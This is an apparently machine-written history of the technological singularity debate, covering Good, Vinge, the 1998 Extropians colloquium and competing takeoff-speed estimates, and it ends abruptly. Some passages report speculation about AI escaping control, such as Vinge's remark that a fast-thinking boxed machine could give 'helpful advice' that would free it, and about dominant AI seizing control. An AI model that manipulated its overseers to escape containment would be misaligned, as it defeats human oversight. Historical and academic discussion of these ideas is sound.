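# The technological singularity and the early debate over how fast AI would pass from human-level to superhuman

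## Where the idea came from and who debated it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when machines more intelligent than people change the world so fast, or so strangely, that earlier expectations no longer apply. Writers disagree about whether the speed or the strangeness matters, whether the singularity will happen, when it would happen, and whether the change would take hours or a century. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. From the 1990s, a small circle of futurists debated it, mostly by email.

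In this debate, *human-level AI* means a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do, about as well. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Takeoff* is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast or hard takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow or soft one lasts years, decades or longer, though authors draw the lines in different places. Writers also often discussed two other technologies. *Uploading* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind as a computer program, perhaps much faster than the original ran. *Molecular nanotechnology* means building objects to atomic precision with machines the size of molecules. It mattered because it would let an intelligent machine turn its designs into physical objects quickly.

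### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The history of the word "singularity" in this debate begins with a long tribute that Stanislaw Ulam wrote to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam paraphrased the conversation without dating it, did not mention thinking machines, and left unclear which of the two men supplied the phrase. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity, so the speaker may have had unpredictability in mind rather than endless growth. That reading is a guess about a second-hand phrase, and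 citing von Neumann as a prophet of superhuman AI requires much more guesswork.

The idea of machines designing better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and that nobody would need to work. The result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

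The version everybody quotes is later: Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good worked it up from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces along with the central passage. Much of the paper concerns the brain. Good wanted to explain thought by a theory of "subassemblies" of neurons, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The famous argument takes up only a few lines. Set out in steps, it runs:

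1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

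The first three steps are nearly true by definition. If the machine is the best that people could build, and it surpasses people at building machines, then it should be able to build something better than itself. Step 4 needs more support, because one round of improvement doesn't guarantee another of the same size, and nothing in the passage indicates how long a round would take. Yet this is the step where Good wrote "unquestionably". He also began with a machine already far above any human, so he skipped the stretch between human-level AI and superintelligence, which his successors argued about most.

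Quotations often omit the condition in step 5. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web page on organism.earth, ends the sentence at "need ever make". The full sentence is much less optimistic, because people would be relying on the machine itself to tell them how to control it. Good thought it curious that people rarely raised this point outside science fiction. Yet his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

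### Vinge's two texts

Vernor Vinge combined the word "singularity" with the argument. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

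Vinge's *Omni* article already contains the essentials of the idea. He predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence of this impenetrability, he reported that science-fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He said that to set a story more than a century ahead and keep its world intelligible, a writer had to put a nuclear war in between.

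Ten years later he gave the idea its standard statement, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. To head off the complaint that AI enthusiasts are always thirty years from success, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it:

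- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between computers and people so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades. He grouped the network and interface routes as "intelligence amplification" and thought them probably much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped they would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was not sure, because an amplified human would still have instincts that evolution had shaped for deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might be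 kinder.

Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The comparison gives a reason to expect some acceleration, but one earlier transition can't establish how fast the next would be. Vinge acknowledged that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or a day after the machines woke.

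Vinge read Ulam's account of von Neumann as describing ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He credited Good with recognizing that machine intelligence could run away, but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep it locked up. A machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Vinge called such a machine *weakly superhuman* if its mind was equivalent to a human's but ran faster. *Strong superhumanity* would be a better kind of mind, and he illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

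Vinge also described how his prediction might fail, in a passage that enthusiasts tend to overlook. Single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Or the philosophers who thought machine minds impossible might be right. Then hardware would level off early in the new century, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and no machine would ever develop a mind. But if a singularity was possible, Vinge thought it was unavoidable, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage in business and war that banning it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first.

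### The people and the places

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied much of the hardware argument. His book *Mind Children* (1988) compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the brain's computing power, and Vinge cited it for that growth trend. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for machines that read print aloud, brought the singularity to its largest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which treated it as the continuation of a long exponential curve.

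Max More, a philosopher, co-founded the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists interested in life extension, nanotechnology and the redesign of human beings. Much of the early argument took place on its email list, known as the Extropians list. Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research before turning to economics, became the most persistent critic of the claim that AI would pass suddenly from human-level to superhuman. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later taught at Oxford, gave the subject its most systematic treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no formal training in AI and was still in his teens when he joined the debate, argued that the transition would be very fast, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to work on superhuman AI.

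In 1998 Hanson tried to get these people to debate the same topic at the same time. In his experience, conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on any topic long enough to test it. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he therefore invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Each could write up to 1,500 words, according to his *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Vinge would answer the comments in writing, and then anyone could join two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list, beginning on 6 September. Vinge had warned that his teaching might slow his replies. To spare him the rest of the list's traffic, Hanson arranged for him and the commentators to receive only the messages with "singularity" in the subject line, as he announced in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998).

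The people invited to comment included Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and Gunther Stent, the biologist whose forecast of an end to progress Vinge had treated as the main alternative to his own. None of these eight sent a comment. The thirteen who did were Gregory Benford, Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Several were regulars in the same futurist circles, and their objections reflected this. Elsewhere, the objection Vinge had met most often was that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. Here, he noticed, the most common complaint was about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The colloquium is therefore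 a good record of how people who took superhuman AI seriously disagreed with one another, but not of what scientists in general thought of it.

In *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), Hanson had asked participants to settle on a few central issues and to offer "evidence and analysis" rather than declarations of belief. But by 11 September, in a post headed *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he was complaining that many people preferred to discuss their own concept of the singularity instead of Vinge's. Yudkowsky saw no harm in that, because he thought Vinge's statements were correct but too abstract to debate until somebody developed them into a specific model. He later did so at length in *Singularity Analysis*, which began as a response to issues from the colloquium. Eight of the thirteen comments reappeared in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and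 colleagues, 2013), a chapter of an anthology that More edited with Natasha Vita-More.

Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their debate in late 2008 in a long exchange of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. By then the debate had narrowed to whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, or whether progress would stay spread across many firms and inventors, as it had in the past.

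### When it starts and how long it lasts

Much of the confusion in these exchanges came from mixing up when superhuman AI will arrive with how long the transition to it will take once machines reach the human level. Vinge's estimate of thirty years concerns the first question, and his remark that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye" concerns the second. The answers are independent, so someone could expect human-level AI in 2100 and superintelligence the following week, or human-level AI in 2030 and then forty years of gradual improvement. Faster computers might bring human-level AI sooner without shortening the transition to superhuman AI.

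Hanson (1998), in another post headed *Singularity*, drew the distinction on the second day of the open discussion. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that if humanity's descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, they might well build superhuman AI and live in a world that is very hard to picture now. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected such machines within a few decades and thought they would need only a few years to transform themselves and everything around them. Hanson wanted a separate argument for that rapid transformation, and did not think Vinge had supplied one.

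In his contribution to the colloquium, as Vinge quoted it in his reply, More distinguished the assumption that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI from the assumption that the world would change almost at once after superintelligence appeared. A person can accept the first and reject the second, since a machine might become superintelligent in a week but take decades to change the world because it would depend on factories, experiments and people.

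## What writers meant by the singularity

More's objection was about speed. Other commentators in the colloquium attacked a claim about knowledge, and Bostrom opened his comment by trying to separate the two. Authors used "the singularity" for different things, he wrote, and sometimes one author did so on different occasions. He distinguished three claims:

- *Verticality*: technological development becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of progress over time looks almost vertical.
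- *Superintelligence*: minds that surpass human minds come into existence.
- *Unpredictability*: there is a point beyond which people living before it cannot know what the world will be like.

Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that no amount of evidence or thought would help anyone predict what follows. People in 1900 knew little about 2000, but they might have known more with better evidence and more thought. Bostrom took Vinge to believe all three claims but could not tell which of them were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity. Superintelligence might arrive and technology might advance very rapidly, yet the result might be roughly what people expected. Bostrom asked whether that would mean there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that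 people did not misunderstand each other.

Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and that nothing had to become infinite. He had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity, where it means a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. His 1993 paper, which also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, likewise defines the singularity as a point where people must discard their old models. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) added that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regular property disappears, with or without an infinity. For example, the V-shaped graph of a number's absolute value has no defined slope at its lowest point, although its value there is only zero. Many people instead associated "singularity" with a curve that reaches infinity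 on a definite date. Peter McCluskey, who feared that the word encouraged apocalyptic thinking, suggested "the transcendence". Vinge liked this alternative, though he noted its religious associations.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, had divided the concept differently, as Broderick reported in his own comment. In Sandberg's *Transcension*, people use augmentation or uploading to become something completely different and unknowable. His *Inflexion Point* is the moment when the S-shaped curve of progress begins to flatten. His *Prediction Horizon* is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too weird. The Prediction Horizon is close to Bostrom's Unpredictability. The Inflexion Point is almost the opposite of a runaway, because change is fastest then and slows afterward, though an observer just before it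 could easily mistake the curve for an exponential.

Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of his three versions of the singularity, because it was so overwhelming that people stopped asking questions. In December, Sandberg (1998) complained on the Extropians list that everybody seemed to have their own definition. He preferred to think of the singularity as a process in which technology, knowledge and human development feed back on one another and grow ever stronger. This process wouldn't need a superhuman AI, since humankind's collective intelligence might grow fast enough by itself.

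Yudkowsky later sorted the writers into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). The *accelerating change* school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technology follows smooth curves, so the arrival of new inventions can be roughly forecast. Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than humans will do. The *intelligence explosion* school, where Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, holds that minds able to build better minds will set off a feedback loop. Yudkowsky pointed out that mild versions of these views are compatible but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099 is claiming to foresee what superhuman minds will do with hardware, and assuming that they won't speed up the trend.

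### Cases where the meanings come apart

Verticality can occur without the other two. If self-copying factories doubled their output every month but made only existing products, output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, yet no superhuman mind would be involved and anyone could forecast what the factories would make. Bostrom considered a more realistic case, in which engineers master molecular nanotechnology but never build a superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by the standards of his day, but no singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would still be a huge task. Vinge agreed, and thought progress would eventually level off as the design problems became too complex.

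Superintelligence and extreme speed can also occur together without Unpredictability. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would send out colonizers in every direction, so its territory would grow as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Hardly anything could change the universe faster, but the rough shape of this expansion is easy to predict.

Slow change, such as Hanson's billion years of steady improvement, could also lead to a world beyond the understanding of anyone today, even if no single decade seemed remarkable to the people living through it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge allowed for a slow singularity that took years and whose beginning and end were open to debate. So he can't have meant Verticality to be part of the definition, although his phrase "the blink of an eye" suggested it.

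Damien Sullivan offered a harder case in the open discussion, of which fifteen posts survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He suggested that large firms are already superhuman minds. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on more analysis than any individual could do. In Silicon Valley, companies form, dissolve and recombine as projects require. Sullivan concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity had already happened, or was still under way, and that language, money, writing and law had produced it.

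If Superintelligence means only that something can do what no individual can, Sullivan is right. Vinge took a similar view in 2005, when he called humanity as a whole "a greater-than-human source of wisdom". But a firm looks more like many human minds than a better kind of mind, because it depends on its members for ideas and people can usually understand its work one part at a time. Sullivan also described a future that would meet the definition of Unpredictability but not Verticality. If human beings stopped being separate individuals and merged into a shared pool of thinking abilities, novelists could no longer imagine stories about them, but an economist might record only a modest rise in national income.

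If the singularity is defined by what people can predict, it can occur for some people and not others. *Re: Black Goo*, a 1997 message, argues that if someone found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for that person, even while computing power exploded. It recommends using "singularity" for the explosion and "horizon" for the limit of prediction. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, also preferred to speak of a horizon. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they could not follow the developments that mattered even in 1998.

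Vinge defended the word "singularity" on 19 September, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues. He conceded that a person who became greater than human would see the event as a horizon. But "horizon" suggested to him the kind of technological change that flexible human minds had absorbed before, whereas he expected a difference like the one between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. It also implied that the same person would be there before and after. Vinge compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child, which he thought too large a change to call a horizon, even if one could describe the child as an enhanced embryo. He also had in mind computer systems whose processes constantly form and dissolve. If such processes were as capable as people, it would be unclear what counted as one lasting self.

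His example of the embryo supports the point about identity but weakens the one about prediction. Doctors can foresee much of an embryo's development, although the embryo can foresee none of it. So an observer with the right knowledge can predict how a being will change, even if it changes past recognition. The critics thought humans might have such knowledge about superhuman minds.

### Goldfish, insects and the limits of prediction

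Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. He didn't set this out as a formal argument. To get from the comparison to an unknowable future, though, he needed something like the following four claims, and his critics between them disputed all four:

1. Superhuman minds will control the parts of life that matter to people.
2. Humans will be to those minds as goldfish are to humans.
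3. A creature in the goldfish's position can predict nothing useful about the minds above it.
4. People who don't understand the minds in control can't predict anything about the world those minds make.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that superhuman minds would take control. He called an AI *dominant* if it seized control of every area in which humans think their own dominance important. He named the claim that such AIs would emerge within a few decades the *Dominant AI Hypothesis*, and he thought it highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may lack the desire or the ability to run other people's lives, and Nielsen gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one counts as dominance. If superhuman machines wanted a niche that people did not occupy,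 many areas of human life could stay much the same and be as predictable as before.

Vinge thought such coexistence plausible and imagined superintelligences preferring the surface of a neutron star, but he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in human territory. Bacteria are also a convenient example of coexistence. Bison, by contrast, lost most of their land even though they did not compete with farmers for jobs or political office.

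Hanson criticized the comparison with goldfish because it places all minds on a single scale, where each creature is baffled by anything far enough above it. He thought people differ from goldfish in kind. Goldfish seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas humans have general language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems and narrow ones. A general system can express a wide range of claims and, given time, compute a huge range of results. Hanson pointed out that even some very stupid computer programs could in this sense understand almost anything if somebody explained it in enough detail.

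People could also draw on computer science, neuroscience and studies of animal behavior when thinking about other kinds of mind. If understanding the new minds required new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think that humans could not develop them or learn them from others. He cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work. He thought the future was only as hard to foresee as usual, while Vinge saw an opaque wall across it.

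Sullivan took a stronger position in his comment, arguing that humans can act as universal Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can carry out any computation given enough memory and time. On this view, a superhuman mind might differ from a human one in degree, as a computer with sixteen megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes. Sullivan saw no evidence that a superhuman mind would differ from a human one in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

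Yudkowsky replied to Sullivan in *Singularity Analysis* with what he called the *complexity barrier*. His example was a computation whose result no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) internal states could produce. A person with unlimited paper and time could work through it step by step, just as a trained dog could push a Turing machine's symbols around without understanding them. But a brain has only about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between its neurons, so the person could follow small pieces of the process but never understand the whole. Yudkowsky doubted that real superintelligences would often deal in processes that large, so he added that a person might fail to understand even a short program if too many of its properties interacted at once.

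The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because machine states and neural connections are different units. But Yudkowsky was right that carrying out a process differs from understanding it, which is a serious problem for Sullivan's argument. Hanson's partial answer was that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. That answer works for an airliner, which its designers can divide into parts, but it would not work for a program whose parts made sense only together. Neither man could know which kind of thing a superhuman mind would be.

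Hal Finney, a programmer, accepted for the sake of argument that humans would be like insects to posthumans, but he denied that this would leave humans unable to predict anything. He wrote in a post that insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, but their instincts contain a model of the world that may still work when a human appears. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is the right response to humans because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have done very well alongside people. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behavior that affected them, without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

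This refutes the claim that a lower mind can predict nothing about a higher one. It is less reassuring for humans, because insects owe their useful instincts to natural selection over a great many generations that lived among large animals, and humans would have no such history with posthumans. Insects also fail badly when people do something new, such as spraying insecticide or lighting a lamp.

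Nielsen argued that even people with no insight into superhuman minds could make predictions about their world. He called the claim that people cannot predict anything beyond the arrival of dominant AI the *Incomprehensibility Hypothesis*. He pointed out that prediction requires only that some possible futures be more likely than others. Nobody knew for certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but people could reasonably give Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole.

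Nielsen thought the safest predictions about the world after dominant AI were about what would remain impossible. Even a dominant AI probably couldn't signal faster than light, because special relativity implies that anyone who could do so could also send messages into the past. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used facts known since the 1920s, so established physics may imply many more limits that nobody has noticed. Nielsen's third example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out a logic circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. The full circuit can be exponentially larger than the description, and computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve the problem efficiently. Nielsen wrote that they had proved the same for quantum computers, but that question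 is still open. He admitted that these limits were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

His election example left out one kind of failure. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message, observed that people in 1798 could not predict 1898 and that science-fiction writers are wrong all the time. Vinge, however, worried about being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. A voter in 1996 knew the candidates' names, but nobody can give a probability to an outcome that has never occurred to them. The message said that people could in fact imagine lots of possibilities after a singularity, and would probably be able to follow an explanation of whatever happened.

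Bostrom's predictions were more social. If several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should help predict some of their behavior. If people managed to give the first superintelligence the values they intended, those values would help predict the world it made. He also complained that if nothing after the singularity were knowable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could anticipate the effects of any action. This identifies a bad consequence of believing in Unpredictability, but doesn't show that Unpredictability is false.

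Yudkowsky aimed his second argument, the *simplicity barrier*, at predictions like these. He argued that most of the detail in human life comes from evolution, physics on the everyday scale, and the need to bargain and compete with others. A superintelligence would have no reason to keep that detail and might rebuild everything from the beginning. People who ask how the singularity will *change* the world therefore carry over assumptions that may no longer hold. His test for a prediction was whether one could explain it to an AI that began with no assumptions. Economic predictions might fail this test, because there might be only one agent, or nothing scarce to compete over.

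That is a good test, but some of the predictions pass it. Bostrom's economic claim applied only if there were several competing agents. Nielsen's limits depend on fundamental physics and mathematics, which a superintelligence could not change. Yudkowsky himself claimed less for his two barriers than his tone suggested. He concluded that people at the present level of intelligence would never understand the *internal* workings of superhuman minds, but said he might bet that their visible behavior would follow a few simple rules. Similarly, a chess player who always loses to a computer can predict the result of the next game but not the computer's moves.

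### Vinge's milder claim

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and still supported the strong claim of unknowability only out of intuition. He was prepared to defend a weaker claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had even come to find it plausible that a superhuman could be fairly familiar. Most human thought is unconscious, he reasoned, so a superhuman might have a conscious self not much deeper than a person's and an enormously more powerful unconscious. To other people it would look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

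Hanson found it hard to object much to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable", but it is so mild that it is hard to see what would refute it. On 16 September Vinge restated his position to the list in those terms, and Hanson gave up on the focused debate he had planned. Hanson wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He complained that this concept did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

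The stronger wording survived in Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a later talk by Vinge, which still describes what comes after the transformation as "unknowable". Philosophers have tended to drop the claim of unpredictability. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that AI agents able to improve themselves will soon surpass ordinary human intelligence many times over. This definition includes superintelligence and speed, but not unpredictability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also dropped the idea of a sudden break. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already started and that people would live through the singularity gradually, getting used to each new wonder as it came.

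## The timescales proposed, from hours to a century

Vinge would not defend his timing, but he published figures, and so did several of his critics. Their estimates range from a fraction of a second to several centuries. Much of this spread is because the writers were timing different things.

### Vinge's month or two

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the singularity would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off, and that machines might seem to have woken all at once. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that, and answered that the post-human era would have begun. He was asking about a date shortly after the awakening, and didn't say that the transformation would take a month or two or be complete by then.

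In the same paper, Vinge also wrote that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century. That would speed history up about ten-thousandfold, but the changes could still take a hundred years. For a transition lasting hours, he pointed to the novelist Greg Bear. He later cited Bear's story "Blood Music" as his example of such a transition. The story is about engineered blood cells that become intelligent, so his one illustration of the fastest case was fictional and didn't involve computers.

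Readers shortened Vinge's figures. In his comment for the 1998 colloquium, Hanson rearranged Vinge's phrases so that the awakening itself seemed to take a month or two. More took Vinge to assume that everything would change within "hours or days or, at most, a few weeks", which is shorter than the longer of Vinge's two figures. Vinge did not correct him in his reply. He expected the transition to be "superfast", though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

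### Where "hard" and "soft" takeoff came from

Vinge's 1993 paper describes a "runaway" and an awakening, but doesn't use the word "takeoff" in its account of the singularity's arrival. He doesn't use it in a *Wired* interview either (Kelly, 1995, *Singular Visionary*). He said only this about the speed of the transition: once people had machines as smart as themselves, they would "soon thereafter" have smarter ones. (He also said the singularity would come within fifty years if his ideas were right, but that is about when it would arrive, not how long the transition would take.) The term is also missing from *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), an essay for a science-fiction convention.

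In his replies at the colloquium, Vinge used "soft take-off" and "hard take-off" without defining them. Hanson's comment, which Vinge was answering, had already quoted "soft take-off" as one of Vinge's phrases. So Vinge had probably begun using it between 1996 and 1998, though he may have picked it up from someone else. In the open discussion, he used the terms to classify the possibilities for planning purposes: the singularity doesn't happen, nobody can recognize it, there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft one. He didn't say how long either kind of takeoff would last.

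Hanson wrote that Vinge saw rapidly accelerating progress "instead of" a soft takeoff taking "about a century". If Vinge did say this, a century was his figure for the scenario he considered less likely, and it would be wrong to cite him as predicting a century-long takeoff. Hanson gave no source for the words. They appear in neither the *Wired* interview nor the 1996 essay, although Hanson took other phrases from the interview. They probably come from a different interview. Hanson mentioned in his introduction to the colloquium that Vinge had given several, and Vinge recalled one with Max and Natasha More in 1997. Vinge's own statement has not been found, so the figure rests on Hanson's quotation alone.

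Vinge gave his own numbers later, in a conference talk. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors, while a soft takeoff takes years (Vinge, 2005). Neither term covers a takeoff lasting between about four days and a few years. In 3:AM Magazine's *time will tell*, an interviewer describing the idea to Vinge extended the soft takeoff to "maybe even decades."

Vinge listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Moravec's 1999 book *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* as examples of soft takeoff. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and set the singularity at 2045, which implies a takeoff of roughly sixteen years. Vinge described Moravec's scenario as one in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on everywhere else, but did not say how long it would take.

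### Other people's figures

Yudkowsky gave several durations in 1998, which are compatible because each measures a different period. His comment for the colloquium divided the singularity into two stages. *Horizon* begins when the first mind that surpasses humans in at least one field starts to complicate history, and it can last a generation. *Transcend* begins with a *seed AI*, his term for an AI built to understand and rewrite its own design, and the rise in intelligence from there "can take a fraction of a second". He added that writing the seed AI "usually" takes under a year, although nobody has ever seen this done.

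In a post of 18 September, included in the selection by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain's and a Manhattan Project to help him. With much less computing power, it would take him perhaps ten. The singularity would then follow "between one hour and one year later". That interval starts when the AI is already superhuman, so it does not include the rise from human level. It mostly reflects how soon such an AI could obtain very fast technology, such as molecular machines.

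Hanson also quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky imagined human-equivalent computers designing faster computers, with each generation taking half as long as the last. In this scenario, computing power reaches infinity about four years after the process begins.

More gave the longest range. He thought that after human-level AI, enormous improvements in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries", because faster thinking alone would not produce better ideas about intelligence. Bostrom measured from an earlier point, when researchers have hardware powerful enough for superintelligence. His intuition was that the software might then take as little as a few years to develop.

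In June of the same year, Hanson (1998) suggested in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in "roughly another century and a half". That figure is the wait before fast growth starts, not the length of a takeoff.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined takeoff as the period between a machine reaching human-level general intelligence and reaching superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

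| Author | Year | Duration | Clock starts | Clock stops | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | A month or two, or a day or two | Machines "wake" | No end given; the post-human era has begun | Analogy |
| Vinge, according to Hanson | 1998 | About a century (soft) | Not stated | Not stated | None quoted |
| Yudkowsky, comment | 1998 | Up to a generation | First mind superhuman in some field | Seed AI begins improving itself | Assertion |
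| Yudkowsky, comment | 1998 | As little as a fraction of a second | Seed AI begins improving itself | Superintelligence | Feedback argument, no calculation |
| Yudkowsky, post | 1998 | One hour to one year | AI with superhuman scientific abilities | Singularity | An "amateur's grasp" of fast technology |
| Yudkowsky, essay quoted by Hanson | By 1998 | About four years | Human-equivalent computers start designing computers | Infinite computing power | Arithmetic, as an illustration |
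| Bostrom, comment | 1998 | Perhaps a few years | Adequate hardware | Superintelligence | Intuition |
| More | 1998 | Years, decades or centuries | Human-level AI | Enormous gains in intelligence | Reasons for delay, no calculation |
| Vinge | 2005 | Perhaps under 100 hours (hard) | Transition begins | Transition is complete | No calculation |
| Vinge | 2005 | Years (soft) | Open to debate | Open to debate | No calculation |
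| Kurzweil | 2005 | Sixteen years | Human-level AI in 2029 | Singularity in 2045 | Extrapolated trends |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Minutes to days; months to years; decades to centuries | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Definitions |

The writers' labels for takeoff speed don't correspond closely. If human-level AI took five years to become superintelligent, Vinge would call the takeoff soft and Bostrom would call it moderate. Yudkowsky's range of an hour to a year doesn't start at human level. If it did, it would cover most of Bostrom's fast class and his moderate class up to one year. A takeoff of three weeks has no clear place in Bostrom's scheme, because his fast class stops at days and his moderate class starts at months.

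### One history on several clocks

Suppose a machine reaches human level and thinks a million times faster than a person. A hundred hours later, it far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. But it has no factories, and people are slow to grant it money or authority, so its inventions take thirty years to transform ordinary life.

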